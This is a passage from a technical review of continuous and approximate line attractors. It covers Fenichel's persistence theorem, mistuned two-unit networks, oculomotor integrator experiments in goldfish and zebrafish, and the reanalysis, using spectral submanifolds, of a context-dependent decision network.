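Although the fixed points change completely, the segment leaves a trace. At w = 0.99, the sum settles at 1.005 instead of 1, so nearby states still fall quickly onto a line, which lies 0.0036 from the old one. They then creep along it with a time constant of 100. A theorem that Neil Fenichel published in 1971 shows that this is not a peculiarity of the two-unit network. Ságodi and colleagues use a special case from Jones, in *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory*, for manifolds that consist entirely of fixed points. Let y be the position along the manifold, z the displacement from it and ε the size of the perturbation. The system then has the form

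dy/dt = εg(y, z, ε)

dz/dt = h(y, z, ε)

In the two-unit network, d corresponds to y and s corresponds to z. With ε = 1 − w, the equations become dd/dt = −εd and ds/dt = 2 − (2 − ε)s. The theorem has four conditions.

The original manifold must be compact, meaning bounded and including its edges. An infinitely long line attractor doesn't qualify, because even a tiny tilt moves its far parts arbitrarily far. Ságodi and colleagues argue that limits on energy keep neural activity bounded anyway. If the manifold has edges, the flow there must also meet a condition set out in *Slow Invariant Manifolds of Slow-Fast Dynamical Systems* (2020), and trajectories may leave the perturbed manifold through its edges.

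The equations must be smooth, with as many continuous derivatives as we want the resulting manifold to have. The threshold function fails this requirement because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

Normal hyperbolicity requires a gap between fast and slow dynamics. For a line of fixed points, the eigenvalues in all side directions must have real parts that stay at least a fixed distance from zero along the whole line, and these must be negative if the line is to attract. When there is already movement along the manifold, *An Invariant Manifold Theory for ODEs and Its Applications* (Yang, 2009) requires attraction from the side to be at least r times as fast as any stretching or shrinking along the manifold. The manifold that survives perturbation then has r continuous derivatives.

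Finally, the perturbation must be small both in value and in its first derivatives. Suppose the coordinate z in the side direction of a line attractor obeys dz/dt = −2z, and add 0.01 sin(1000z) to the right-hand side. The added term never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope of 10 at z = 0 outweighs the −2, so the line there now repels and two new attracting lines appear at z = ±0.0026.

If all four conditions hold and ε is small enough, the perturbed system has a slow manifold of the same shape as the original, at a distance from it proportional to ε. If the original manifold is attracting, so is the new one. The speed along the new manifold is also proportional to ε, but the direction depends on the perturbation, so the fixed points may not survive. A ring attractor, for example, typically becomes either a ring of alternating stable states and saddles or a periodic orbit that the state slowly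 follows.

### Networks with thresholds

In the two-unit network, the lack of smoothness matters little because the kinks in the threshold function touch the original segment only at its two ends. Between them the equations are exactly linear, so we can solve them explicitly instead of relying on the theorem. Larger networks are harder to analyze. Ságodi and colleagues examine a model of the fruit fly's sense of direction in which six units form a ring attractor shaped like a hexagon. Units cross their thresholds at the corners of the hexagon, and any trajectory around the ring must pass through those corners.

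They respond by requiring the manifold to attract from everywhere, and cite a result by Simpson (2018), in *Dimension reduction for slow-fast, piecewise-smooth, continuous systems of ODEs*. This result is weaker than Fenichel's. For equations made of two linear pieces, Simpson proves that trajectories near the old manifold stay within a distance proportional to ε, as long as the slow motion does not carry them over its edge. The proof does not establish that a slow manifold exists inside this region. That may be enough for memory, since the state stays close to where the manifold used to be and the slow equations alone still approximate its motion.

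Simpson also shows why the attraction has to be global. In a system of three fast and two slow variables, the fast eigenvalues on each side of the boundary all have negative real parts, yet the fast dynamics are unstable at the boundary itself, so checking eigenvalues region by region would miss the instability. When the slow variables moved at 0.05 times the speed of the fast ones, simulated trajectories stayed near the manifold. When the ratio was small enough, they appeared to have no bounded attractor. Slower drift was destabilizing because the state spent longer near the boundary, where attraction fails.

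An alternative for threshold networks is to directly compute the manifolds, the curves and surfaces along which states approach or leave a saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) gives an algorithm for this. In one system with 25 variables, the algorithm found a 24-dimensional surface separating states that end at a fixed point from those that end in a cycle. In the two-unit network at w = 1.01, the diagonal x₁ = x₂ likewise separates states with different long-term behavior.

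### From a slow manifold back to a continuous attractor

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. If a slow manifold is compact, attracting and normally hyperbolic, some change to the equations turns it into a continuous attractor, and that change is nowhere larger than η, the greatest speed along the manifold. At each state near the manifold, the change subtracts the velocity at the closest point on the manifold, multiplied by a factor that fades to zero further away. The velocity on the manifold itself is then zero.

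The greatest drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from a continuous attractor. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) later used this measure and reported values of around 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ for networks trained on a memory task.

But the converse result bounds only the size of the change, while Fenichel's theorem also requires the change to have small derivatives. If a correction of 0.01 fades out over a distance of 0.001, its slope is about 10, as steep as the sine term that split one line into three. A network can therefore be close to a continuous attractor in the sense of the converse result but not close enough for Fenichel's theorem to apply in the other direction. The required change also may not correspond to any setting of the network's weights. In the two-unit network it does, since restoring w to 1 is enough, but the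 general proof doesn't restrict changes to the equations to those that weights can produce.

The greatest drift speed also limits the memory error. If v is that speed, then

average distance between x(t) and x(0) ≤ vt

where the average runs over all starting states on the manifold. The inequality holds for each starting state separately too, because nothing can travel further than its greatest speed multiplied by the time. (The main text of the paper defines the drift as the perturbation, but the proof correctly uses the velocity on the manifold.)

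For w = 0.99, the slow line runs from (1.005, 0) to (0, 1.005). The speed at a point on it is 0.01|d|/√2, which reaches its maximum of 0.0071 at the ends, so the bound at t = 10 is 0.071. By then every difference has shrunk by 9.5 percent, to e⁻⁰·¹ of its initial value. The true error is 0.068 when the network starts at either end and 0.034 on average, so the bound is nearly exact for the worst case and about twice the average.

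The bound becomes less useful with time. The state can never move further than 0.71, the distance from an end of the line to its middle, but the bound passes this distance at t = 100 and reaches the full length of the line at t = 200.

### How small is sufficiently small?

Fenichel's theorem requires a "sufficiently small" perturbation but doesn't specify a size, so, as Yang points out, it leaves open how far the manifold persists in any particular system. In *Geometric proof for normally hyperbolic invariant manifolds* (2015), Capiński and Zgliczyński make the same criticism of the usual proofs. Both papers replace "sufficiently small" with inequalities that one can check. Yang requires the sideways rate to exceed the rate along the manifold by more than the strength of the coupling between the two directions. Capiński and Zgliczyński start from a good guess at the manifold's position and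 bounds on the first derivatives, which a computer can verify rigorously.

In the two-unit network the sum and the difference don't affect each other, so for w below 1 a condition of this kind reduces to 1 + w > 1 − w, which holds for every positive w. At w = 0.5 the slow line still exists, but the memory has a time constant of only 2. The manifold therefore survives much larger changes than the memory does, and the tuning rule, rather than Fenichel's theorem, determines whether the network is useful.

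At w = 0, both eigenvalues are −1, so the gap between them closes. Every straight line through the fixed point is then invariant, and the old direction of memory is no different from any other. The gap can also close locally. With w = 1.01, the attracting curve bends slightly where unit 1 passes 0.990 and unit 2 loses its input, then runs for another 0.011 to the end state at (1, 0), where both eigenvalues are −1. Marraffa and colleagues note that normal hyperbolicity can be tested by comparing rates at the states where paths on the manifold originate, which are found by tracing the paths backward in time. The saddle passes this test, with rates of 2.01 and 0.01. The end states must be tested too, because a path that starts at one stays there, and they fail because their two rates are equal. They would still survive further small changes because they are hyperbolic fixed points, so the theorem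 about manifolds isn't needed to show this.

Drift along a line can be slow even when there is no gap. Suppose the motion along the line is dy/dt = 0.001 sin(2000y). The speed never exceeds 0.001, but the line contains a fixed point every 0.0016 units, and the local rates of growth and decay reach 2. If attraction toward the line is also at rate 2, there is no gap between the rates along the line and the rate of attraction toward it.

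Yang also analyses cases where the sideways attraction weakens as the perturbation shrinks. A smaller perturbation doesn't necessarily help then, because the manifold also becomes easier to destroy. Stephen Wiggins proposed handling such cases by increasing the perturbation in small steps and reapplying the theorem after each one, but Carmen Chicone and Weishi Liu later found a gap in the argument. At isolated points where hyperbolicity fails, mathematicians often use the blow-up method, which expands the point into a sphere on which they can distinguish the directions of motion. *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems* (2019) reviews this method.

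These conditions can fail in models of memory too. In addition to the fly model, Ságodi and colleagues built networks of ten tanh units by prescribing three fixed points on a ring and the eigenvalues at each. The main text describes the ring as attracting in all their models, but according to the supplement, displacements of only 10⁻⁵ out of the plane of this ring typically grew, probably because the method controls attraction only at the chosen points. Another of their models forms a perfect ring only with infinitely many units, so a finite network counts as a perturbation of the ideal one. In very small networks of this type, the ring disappears and only the plane that contained it remains as a slow manifold.

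### An approximate attractor or a list of fixed points?

Ságodi and colleagues call a fast-attracting manifold with sufficiently slow drift an approximate continuous attractor. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* had already described a line of very small drift as an approximation to a continuous attractor. The term explains something only if it adds information beyond a list of fixed points and their eigenvalues. We can test this on the two mistuned networks by starting them from states spread evenly along each slow curve.

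| | w = 0.99 | w = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed points | 1 | 2 |
| Greatest drift speed | 0.0071 | 0.0070 |
| Average error at t = 10 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Average error at t = 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| What remains of the memory at t = 1,000 | Almost nothing | Which unit was more active |

Over 10 time units, the networks hold a memory equally well, although their fixed points differ. The stable states at w = 1.01 are especially misleading because their eigenvalues of −1 suggest a fast switch between two options. Only the saddle between them reveals the slow direction. The list of fixed points is even more misleading in the fly model. Random changes to its weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points on the ring, and the number depended on the direction of the change but not on its size. Making the change smaller therefore brings the fixed points no closer to a continuum, although the drift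 speed does fall towards zero.

The term is also broad. By the converse result, any suitable slow manifold becomes a continuous attractor when its drift is removed, so saying that a manifold is near a continuous attractor adds little to saying that it is slow.

Ságodi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a good graded memory must be of this kind if it meets four conditions: its activity corresponds smoothly and almost one-to-one to the remembered value, its drift speed is bounded, it withstands noise in the activity, and it withstands small changes to the dynamics. The last condition draws on a theorem Ricardo Mañé published in 1978, which shows that manifolds that persist under small changes, in a suitably strong sense, must be normally hyperbolic. The claim may not hold for a given brain circuit, because a memory can violate the conditions. For example, a memory that passes activity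 along a chain of units lacks the one-to-one correspondence.

For long memories the fixed points matter more. At t = 1,000, the network with w = 0.99 has lost almost all information about its starting state, while the network with w = 1.01 still holds one bit and will hold it as long as its weights and inputs stay the same. Their average errors are still nearly equal, though, because a point on the line is on average as far from the middle as from the nearer end.

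## Eye-position memory in fish and monkeys

An eye turned to one side tends to spring back to the centre, so its muscles need a steady signal to hold it in place. The command that moves the eye is brief and encodes the eye's velocity rather than its final position. A group of neurons in the hindbrain, the oculomotor integrator, adds up these commands and holds the total as persistent firing. Each neuron fires faster the further the eye turns towards that neuron's side of the brain, and its firing can outlast the command by tens of seconds. The goldfish integrator for horizontal movements has only about 40 neurons.

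Sebastian Seung proposed in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* that these persistent patterns form a line attractor. The idea draws on a roughly linear relationship between the firing rates of two neurons on the same side of the brain, wherever both are active. *Spatial gradients and multidimensional dynamics in a neural integrator circuit* (Miri, Daie and colleagues, 2011) describes this relationship. The patterns that hold the eye at different positions therefore lie close to a line in state space. In Seung's model, a velocity command moves the state along this line.

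### How precise the feedback must be

The tuning rule from the two-unit network, T = τ/|1 − w|, applies here if w is the total strength of the feedback that sustains the slow pattern. For the whole circuit, T is typically 10 to 100 seconds, but τ is less certain. *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations* gives about 5 milliseconds for the decay of a single neuron's firing after a brief input, while Miri and colleagues put membrane and synaptic time constants at 1 to 100 milliseconds. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) found that a model of the zebrafish integrator matched recordings best with a τ of about 1 second.

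| τ | Largest error in w for a 10-second memory | Largest error in w for a 100-second memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 100 milliseconds | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 second | 10% | 1% |

Whether the integrator needs implausibly fine tuning thus depends largely on a quantity for which estimates differ by a factor of 200.

### Retraining and silencing the goldfish integrator

One way to test for a line attractor is to plot the eye's drift velocity against its position. On an exact line attractor, the drift is zero at every position. A leak pulls the eye towards a resting position near the centre and gives a slope of −1/T, where T is the time constant of the drift, while feedback that is too strong gives a positive slope.

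Mensh, Aksay and colleagues (2004) measured this relationship in goldfish. In the light, the eyes typically drifted at less than 1 degree per second, about the same as in humans. Brief darkness made the drift only slightly faster but more variable. After an hour in darkness, the fish held their gaze less well, which suggests that vision helps keep the feedback tuned. The slow drift in the light doesn't require an exact line attractor, because an eye 10 degrees from its resting position, with a time constant of 20 seconds, drifts at only 0.5 degrees per second.

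*Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback* (2004) tested this directly by electronically controlling what goldfish saw. Feedback that mimicked a leaky integrator gradually made the fish's own integrator unstable, as if the brain were correcting a leak that did not exist. Feedback that mimicked an unstable integrator made it leaky. The changes took tens of minutes to hours and could shorten the time constant more than a hundredfold, to less than a second. Normal vision gradually restored stability. In the companion study, *Plasticity and tuning of the time course of analog persistent firing* (2004), the drift in the neurons' firing broadly matched the drift of the eyes, although individual neurons varied.

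Under the tuning rule, reducing the time constant from 100 seconds to 1 second requires w to drop by about 10 percent if τ is 100 milliseconds, but by only 0.5 percent if τ is 5 milliseconds. If τ were 1 second, positive feedback could not produce a time constant below 1 second, so the value fitted to zebrafish larvae may not carry over to adult goldfish. Whatever τ is, the brain has to maintain the neutral direction, and visual experience can move that direction's eigenvalue to either side of zero.

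In the two-unit network, the positive feedback came from mutual inhibition, so silencing one unit would destroy the memory. *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator* tested whether the goldfish integrator works the same way, using drugs to silence it on one side of the brain while recording eye position and firing on the other. The eye then drifted in only half of its range. Each side can therefore sustain its own activity, and the paper concludes that inhibition between the sides coordinates the two memories but does not create them. A single straight line with the same Jacobian along its whole length cannot account for drift in only half the range, because the same damage would have the same effect everywhere on the line.

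### More than one slow direction in larval zebrafish

In zebrafish larvae, researchers can image many integrator neurons at once. If only one direction in state space is slow, every neuron's firing should decay with the same time constant after the fast patterns have died away. Miri and colleagues instead found that time constants varied about tenfold among the neurons of a single larva. They estimated firing from calcium signals, and these estimates agreed well with electrode recordings from eight cells, whose time constants ranged from 2.7 to 13.9 seconds.

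Two slow patterns are enough to produce such a spread. If the firing of neuron i is

rᵢ(t) = aᵢ exp(−t/T₁) + bᵢ exp(−t/T₂)

then a neuron that takes part mainly in the slower pattern appears to have a longer memory than one that takes part mainly in the faster pattern.

*Spatial Patterns of Persistent Neural Activity Vary with the Behavioral Context* (Daie, Goldman and Aksay, 2015) provides strong evidence against a single line, even one whose neurons respond to the slow variable through differently curved functions. The recordings covered 204 cells in 13 larvae after two kinds of eye movement. In one, the eyes jumped spontaneously to a new position (a saccade). In the other, they followed a moving pattern until it stopped. Both movements left the eyes about 9 degrees from the centre, so a single slow variable would have had nearly the same value after each, and each cell's activity should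 have decayed in the same way.

The average time constant was 21 seconds after saccades but 6.7 seconds after tracking. Cells' time constants in the two conditions were almost uncorrelated (0.11), whereas the correlation between different sets of trials in the same condition was more than 0.6. Cells towards the tail generally persisted longest after saccades, and cells towards the head after tracking. Two patterns explained over 95 percent of the firing in each condition, and a model of both conditions together used four. The overall level of activity indicates the eye's position, and the pattern across cells indicates whether the eye reached it by a saccade or by tracking.

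Adults may be closer to a single line. When Miri and colleagues reanalysed recordings from pairs of neurons in adult goldfish, the median difference in time constant within a pair was 34 percent, compared with 69 percent in larval zebrafish. But they had only six goldfish pairs, and the two groups differ in species as well as age. They also cite recordings, some from monkeys, in which the timing of neurons' firing relative to eye position changes with the speed of rhythmic head rotation. Models in which neurons' firing decays at unequal rates reproduce this change.

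Unequal decay may even help hold the eye still. According to *Oculomotor plant and neural dynamics suggest gaze control*, the eye and its muscles in larval zebrafish respond over a broad range of timescales, some much longer than a second. Constant firing would then let the eye creep for a while after each movement, whereas a mixture of decaying signals could prevent this.

Other experiments pushed the network's activity off its line. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) show in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* that many models share the same line but differ in how activity returns to it. To choose among the models, they used flashes of light to briefly silence or excite one side of the integrator in larvae whose neurons carried light-sensitive proteins. They measured eye position just before each flash and one second later.

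Silencing the left side moved the eyes towards the centre when they were to the left, and exciting it did the same when they were to the right. The other two combinations had little effect. These results rule out an earlier model, built to explain the goldfish silencing experiments, which had predicted that exciting the left side would drive left-turned eyes further left.

They also show a limit of linearization. At a point on a smooth line attractor, the lasting effect of a small push depends only on its component along the left eigenvector for eigenvalue 0, so reversing the push should reverse the eye movement. But when the eyes were to the left, silencing moved them and excitation hardly did. The comparison is rough because the two proteins don't produce exactly opposite pushes, but the effect of excitation remained lopsided at very low light levels. In the model that Gonçalves and colleagues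 prefer, activity approaches the line from its two sides in directions at right angles to each other. A single Jacobian cannot describe both approaches, even though the motion along the line is slow.

### Remedies for mistuning

One proposal replaces the continuous line attractor with a chain of discrete stable states. Alexei Koulakov and colleagues in 2002, and Mark Goldman and colleagues in 2003, built integrators from bistable parts, which were whole neurons in the first case and dendrites (a neuron's input branches) in the second. Each part needs more input to switch on than to stay on, so a small error in the feedback doesn't switch any of them. The integrator has one stable state for each number of active parts.

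Nygren, Ramirez and colleagues (2019), in *Learning temporal integration from internal feedback*, obtain a similar chain by adding a wavy term to the feedback. For a firing rate r the equation is then

τ dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + γ sin(ωr)

With r between 0 and 1, γ = 0.01 and ω = 20π, the network has ten stable states at w = 1. They lie at r = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, with unstable states between them. The eigenvalue at each stable state is about −0.63/τ, so if τ is 100 milliseconds, a small disturbance decays with a time constant of 0.16 seconds. All the fixed points are hyperbolic, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies. But the network's ability to store a graded quantity depends on the number and spacing of the stable states, which cannot be read from any eigenvalue.

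All ten states persist as long as w stays within about 1 percent of its ideal value, but storing a value as one of them introduces a rounding error of up to 0.05. The network does not respond to steady input weaker than γ, because the barriers that prevent drift also block weak inputs. With a 2 percent leak, the states furthest from zero disappear first. A network that starts at 0.95 then drifts down to about 0.43 and stops, whereas on a leaky line it would drift to zero.

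Slower synapses keep the line but increase τ. Going from 5 to 100 milliseconds makes the drift 20 times slower for the same error in w, without changing where the fixed points are. Delayed feedback has much the same effect. In the simplest model that Nygren and colleagues use, a second population, which stands for the cerebellum, follows a smoothed copy r_C of the integrator's activity and feeds back the difference with strength c:

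dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + c(r_C − r)

dr_C/dt = −r_C + r

Time is in units of one neuron's time constant. For small errors in w, delayed feedback multiplies the memory's time constant by about 1 + c. With w = 0.95, the memory's time constant is 20 without delayed feedback and about 220 with c = 10. The feedback depends on the difference r_C − r, which is zero whenever activity is constant, so the neutral direction remains neutral at w = 1.

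The remaining remedy is to keep correcting w. *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* argued that maintaining a continuous attractor requires plastic synapses. The goldfish experiments show that vision can provide the error signal, but vision may not be necessary at first. Nygren and colleagues raised 18 zebrafish larvae in almost complete darkness and 13 in a normal cycle of light and dark. Five days after fertilization, the average drift rates corresponded to time constants of about 30 seconds in the dark-reared larvae and 26 seconds in the others, which was not a significant difference.

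Their explanation uses the same smoothed copy as a teacher:

dw/dt = η(r_C − r)r

where η is the learning rate. If the integrator leaks, r_C lags behind the falling activity and stays above it, so w rises. If activity grows, r_C lags below it and w falls. In simulations with one saccade every two seconds, the network learned to integrate in about 25 minutes, or roughly 750 saccades. The larvae made one about every 30 seconds, so if learning depends on the number of saccades, it would take them around six hours. That is plausible, since Nygren and colleagues tested them within a day of their first saccades.

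### Dynamics from a wiring diagram

Vishwanathan and colleagues traced 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses in electron microscope images of one larval zebrafish's brainstem. They used the wiring to group the most interconnected neurons into modules, one of which connects mainly to neurons that move the eyes. They then set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to

Wᵢⱼ = ±β Nᵢⱼ / Σₖ Nᵢₖ

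where Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and the sum counts all synapses onto neuron i. The sign depends on whether neuron j is excitatory or inhibitory. A single factor β scales every weight.

This matrix has two leading eigenvalues. Activity in the first eigenvector's pattern would turn both eyes in the same direction, while the second would let them move differently. The wiring therefore suggests two slow directions, in line with the imaging experiments. The linear model also reproduced the range of sensitivities to eye position in neurons from other fish. It failed to do so when Vishwanathan and colleagues counted as synapses all the places where neurons merely came close together. But shuffling connections within two large blocks of neurons hardly affected the results, so the model's match to the recordings supports the division into blocks more than the exact wiring.

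The wiring diagram does not determine how close the eigenvalues are to neutral. An eigenvalue μ of the unscaled matrix gives a time constant of τ/(1 − βμ), and Vishwanathan and colleagues chose the scale factor β and the intrinsic time constant τ to match the recorded persistence. A linear model also cannot contain a chain of isolated stable states. The wiring diagram is therefore good evidence for which activity patterns decay slowly, but not for whether the memory is an exact line, a leaky line or a chain.

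### Telling a line from a chain

| | Exact line | Leaky line | Chain of discrete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift between movements | None | Towards the resting position, faster further out | Towards the nearest stable state |
| After a small push | The eye stays at its new position | It stays briefly, then drifts towards rest | It returns to its old position |
| Slightly weaker feedback | A leak appears | The leak gets faster | The states shift slightly, until the outermost disappear |

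The drift in larvae and the effects of retraining in goldfish rule out an exact line attractor that persists without correction. Larvae can hold their eyes at many positions, which rules out a memory with only two states. But a chain of closely spaced stable positions is much harder to exclude. If 40 neurons each added one step across a range of 30 degrees, neighbouring stable positions would be 0.75 degrees apart, and a straight line fitted to the drift speeds would average over the steps.

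Stimulation experiments also have difficulty distinguishing a slow line from a chain of separate states. Miri and colleagues silenced the integrator for 200 milliseconds and found that the eyes then stayed at their new position until the next saccade. This would happen whether the network had moved along a slow line or jumped to another state in a chain. Gonçalves and colleagues found that stronger light moved the eyes further, but averaging over many flashes would make even a stepwise relationship look smooth. Their preferred model has separate fixed points along its line, though noise makes them hard to detect.

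A decisive test would use pushes smaller than the suspected spacing between stable points and follow the eye after each one, without averaging across trials. If the memory is a chain of such points, the eye would return to where it was before the push. Goldfish whose eye-position memory has been trained to leak offer another test, because a chain could stop the eye at the same few places each time, before it reaches its resting position.

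## A decision network whose line attractor was reinterpreted

The eye-position memory adds up commands to move the eye. Decisions based on noisy evidence need a similar running total, but some of the evidence may be irrelevant. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied this problem in two macaque monkeys and in a recurrent network trained on an equivalent task. They explained the network's choices with a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues, including Mante, later reanalysed a network trained on the same task and explained its choices with a slow curve that contains only a few fixed points.

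On each trial, the monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The strengths of the motion and colour signals varied at random, so the two often indicated different targets. The network received two noisy inputs that represented motion and colour, and two context inputs that indicated which one was relevant. Training specified only the output at the end of the trial, which had to be +1 or −1.

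### The line attractor and the selection vector

Mante and colleagues searched the trained network for fixed points with the sensory inputs off. In each context they found a row of fixed points, with a stable state for one choice at each end. Every point in the row had one eigenvalue close to zero, while the others had strongly negative real parts. The right eigenvector for the near-zero eigenvalue pointed towards the neighbouring points. They therefore called the row an approximate line attractor. Relevant evidence moves the state along it, and the state's position is the running total of that evidence.

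Both sensory inputs push the state along this line in both contexts, so the initial push does not determine which input counts. What matters is where the state settles after the push. If v is the right eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 and w the left one, scaled so that wᵀv = 1, a brief input i moves the state along the line by a lasting amount

wᵀi

Mante and colleagues call w the selection vector. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses the same product to predict the lasting effect of a single pulse of evidence.

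A small extension of the two-unit example from the start shows how this works. Let x₁ be the position along the line and x₂ a pattern that decays:

dx₁/dt = kx₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

The line lies along (1, 0) for every k, but the selection vector is (1, k). Suppose a motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state and a colour pulse adds (1, −1). Both pulses move x₁ by 1 at first. If k = 1, the decay of x₂ then moves x₁ to 2 after the motion pulse and back to 0 after the colour pulse. If k = −1, the outcomes are reversed. Changing k therefore switches which input is relevant without changing the line or the inputs.

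The context input can change the selection vector because the network is nonlinear. The input moves the fixed points to another part of state space, where the tanh functions have different slopes and the Jacobian therefore has different eigenvectors. In a linear network, a constant input would move the fixed points but would not change the selection vector.

Mante and colleagues tested the linear account with 1-millisecond pulses delivered to the full network at one of its fixed points. The linearized dynamics closely matched the average path back to the line attractor. In each context, the selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one all along the line. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this network, at least for brief pulses.

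### What the monkey recordings support

Mante and colleagues recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They combined 388 single-neuron responses with 1,014 responses from small groups of neurons, most of them recorded in separate sessions. During a trial, the combined activity moved gradually along one direction, the choice axis, towards one end or the other. Motion and colour moved it away from the choice axis, along other axes. These axes hardly changed direction between contexts, although the context shifted the activity as a whole.

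Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore still deflected the prefrontal activity more than relevant motion of medium strength did, but it barely affected the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain filters out irrelevant signals before they reach the prefrontal cortex. It also counts against models in which either the choice axis or the input axis turns with the context. The motion results were similar in both monkeys. In monkey F, however, the response to colour closely resembled the response to a choice, so early filtering of colour remains possible in that monkey.

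The recordings provide less evidence about the line attractor itself. The plotted trajectories are averages over correct trials, from 100 milliseconds after the dots appear to 100 milliseconds after they vanish, so they include almost no time without input in which to see whether partly accumulated evidence is held steady. The sideways deflections also shrank before the dots vanished, whereas in the network they lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that the inputs weaken once the monkey has decided. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) reports an early phase of linear accumulation followed by a phase of rotating activity that a line attractor alone does not account for.

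Two other networks in the 2013 paper show that the selection vector does not require a line attractor. The first reproduced an urgency signal, a steady push towards a decision. This network had a single stable fixed point in each context and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted strongly. The urgency signal also produced an asymmetry between the two choices that resembles one in the monkeys' activity. The second network learned from strong, noise-free evidence and formed a saddle where the original network had its line. Both networks used a selection vector in the same way as the original.

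The recordings also do not prove that the context changes the selection vector. The context could instead change the product wᵀi by altering the input pattern i, and a tiny alteration can be enough. With k fixed at 10 in the example above, an input of (1, 0.1) has a lasting effect of 2 and an input of (1, −0.1) has none, although the two patterns are nearly identical. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, which studies a version of the task for rats, concludes that the classical linearized analysis cannot distinguish the candidate mechanisms. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2013) quoted William Newsome, a co-author of the 2013 paper, as saying "we don't know" whether the brain uses the proposed mechanism.

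### Building a spectral submanifold

Marraffa and colleagues studied a network of 100 tanh units that Renate Krause and colleagues had trained on the task. They used spectral submanifolds, which Haller and Ponsioen (2016), in *Nonlinear Normal Modes and Spectral Submanifolds*, developed for mechanical vibrations. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest invariant manifold that is tangent to a chosen set of eigenvectors at a fixed point. The following system is small enough to find one by hand:

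dx/dt = −x

dy/dt = −2.5y + x²

**Start from a known fixed point.** Here it is the origin, with eigenvalues −1 and −2.5. In a network, the usual search finds it.

We can choose the slow eigenvectors by sorting the eigenvalues by their real parts and looking for a wide gap. The eigenvectors on the slow side of the gap span a linear subspace, here the x axis. This axis is not invariant, because the x² term pushes states on it upwards.

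We can bend the surface until it is invariant, using the same method as for the centre manifold. We write the fast variable as a polynomial in the slow one, starting at second order, and match terms. With y = hx², staying on the curve requires dy/dt = −2hx², while the system gives dy/dt = −2.5hx² + x². These agree if h = 2, so the manifold is y = 2x². In a network with many units, the same matching gives linear equations for the coefficients, one order at a time.

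Smoothness is needed to single out the spectral submanifold because every curve y = 2x² + C|x|²·⁵ is invariant and tangent to the x axis. The spectral submanifold is the curve with C = 0, which has infinitely many continuous derivatives at the origin. The other curves have only two.

Substituting the polynomial into the slow equations removes the fast variables and gives the equation of motion on the surface. In the example, this equation is dx/dt = −x. In general, it is a polynomial in the position along the manifold and can have several zeros, each of which is a fixed point.

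The last two steps can also rely on data alone. *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds* (Cenedese, Axås and colleagues, 2022) presents SSMLearn, an algorithm that fits both polynomials to recorded trajectories. Marraffa and colleagues applied it to simulations of their network.

A fitted polynomial can describe regions that no single linear system can. For example, dx/dt = −x + x³ has a stable fixed point at 0 and unstable ones at ±1. The variable y = x/√(1 − x²) obeys dy/dt = −y exactly, but it becomes infinite at x = ±1, so the linear description holds only between the two unstable points. Cenedese and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the equations as if the slow eigenvalues had zero real parts. This keeps the nonlinear terms that matter, so the model can extend past the neighbouring fixed points.

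In the same paper, Marraffa and colleagues show the benefit in a network that generates sine waves. Linearization had given the frequency of such a network but not its amplitude. A sixth-order model on a two-dimensional manifold contains the attracting cycle, which has a frequency of 1.92 hertz in the model and 1.91 in the full network. They also apply the method to a network that stores an angle.

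### The decision network reanalysed

Marraffa and colleagues examined the network separately with the sensory inputs off and on. Without input, they found a stable fixed point close to the origin, where each trial begins. Its slowest eigenvalue was well separated from the rest, so a one-dimensional manifold was enough to describe the slow dynamics. Trajectories quickly approached this curve and then moved slowly along it towards the fixed point. They conclude that the row of slow points in the 2013 paper lies on such a curve. The states for the two choices also exist without input, but activity that starts near the origin does not reach them.

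With the inputs on, activity near the origin no longer settles there. A fixed point with one unstable direction separates the two stable choices. The slow curve consists of the two paths that leave this point along that direction, one towards each choice.

| | Sensory inputs off | Sensory inputs on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the manifold | Stable fixed point | Unstable fixed point |
| Order of the polynomial for the curve | 3 in one fit, 5 in another | 5 |
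| Order of the equation of motion | 5 | 5 |
| Mean distance of trajectories from the curve | About 0.05 | About 0.007 |
| Mean error of predicted trajectories | About 0.05 | About 0.03 |

Once the fast patterns have decayed, an equation in one variable reproduces the motion of all 100 units with small errors. Its fixed points also matched those of the full network. This check is essential on a slow curve, where velocities are so small that a small error can create or remove a fixed point.

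The relevant input determines the choice by moving the unstable point. Positive evidence shifts this point towards the negative choice, so states near the origin move towards the positive one. Negative evidence does the opposite. Varying the irrelevant input between −0.036 and 0.036 had little effect. Marraffa and colleagues also made the two sensory inputs favour opposite choices and gradually blended one context into the other. Halfway through the blend, states near the origin switched from one choice to the other. They confirmed the position of the boundary between the choices in the full state space using finite-time growth rates, which measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate.

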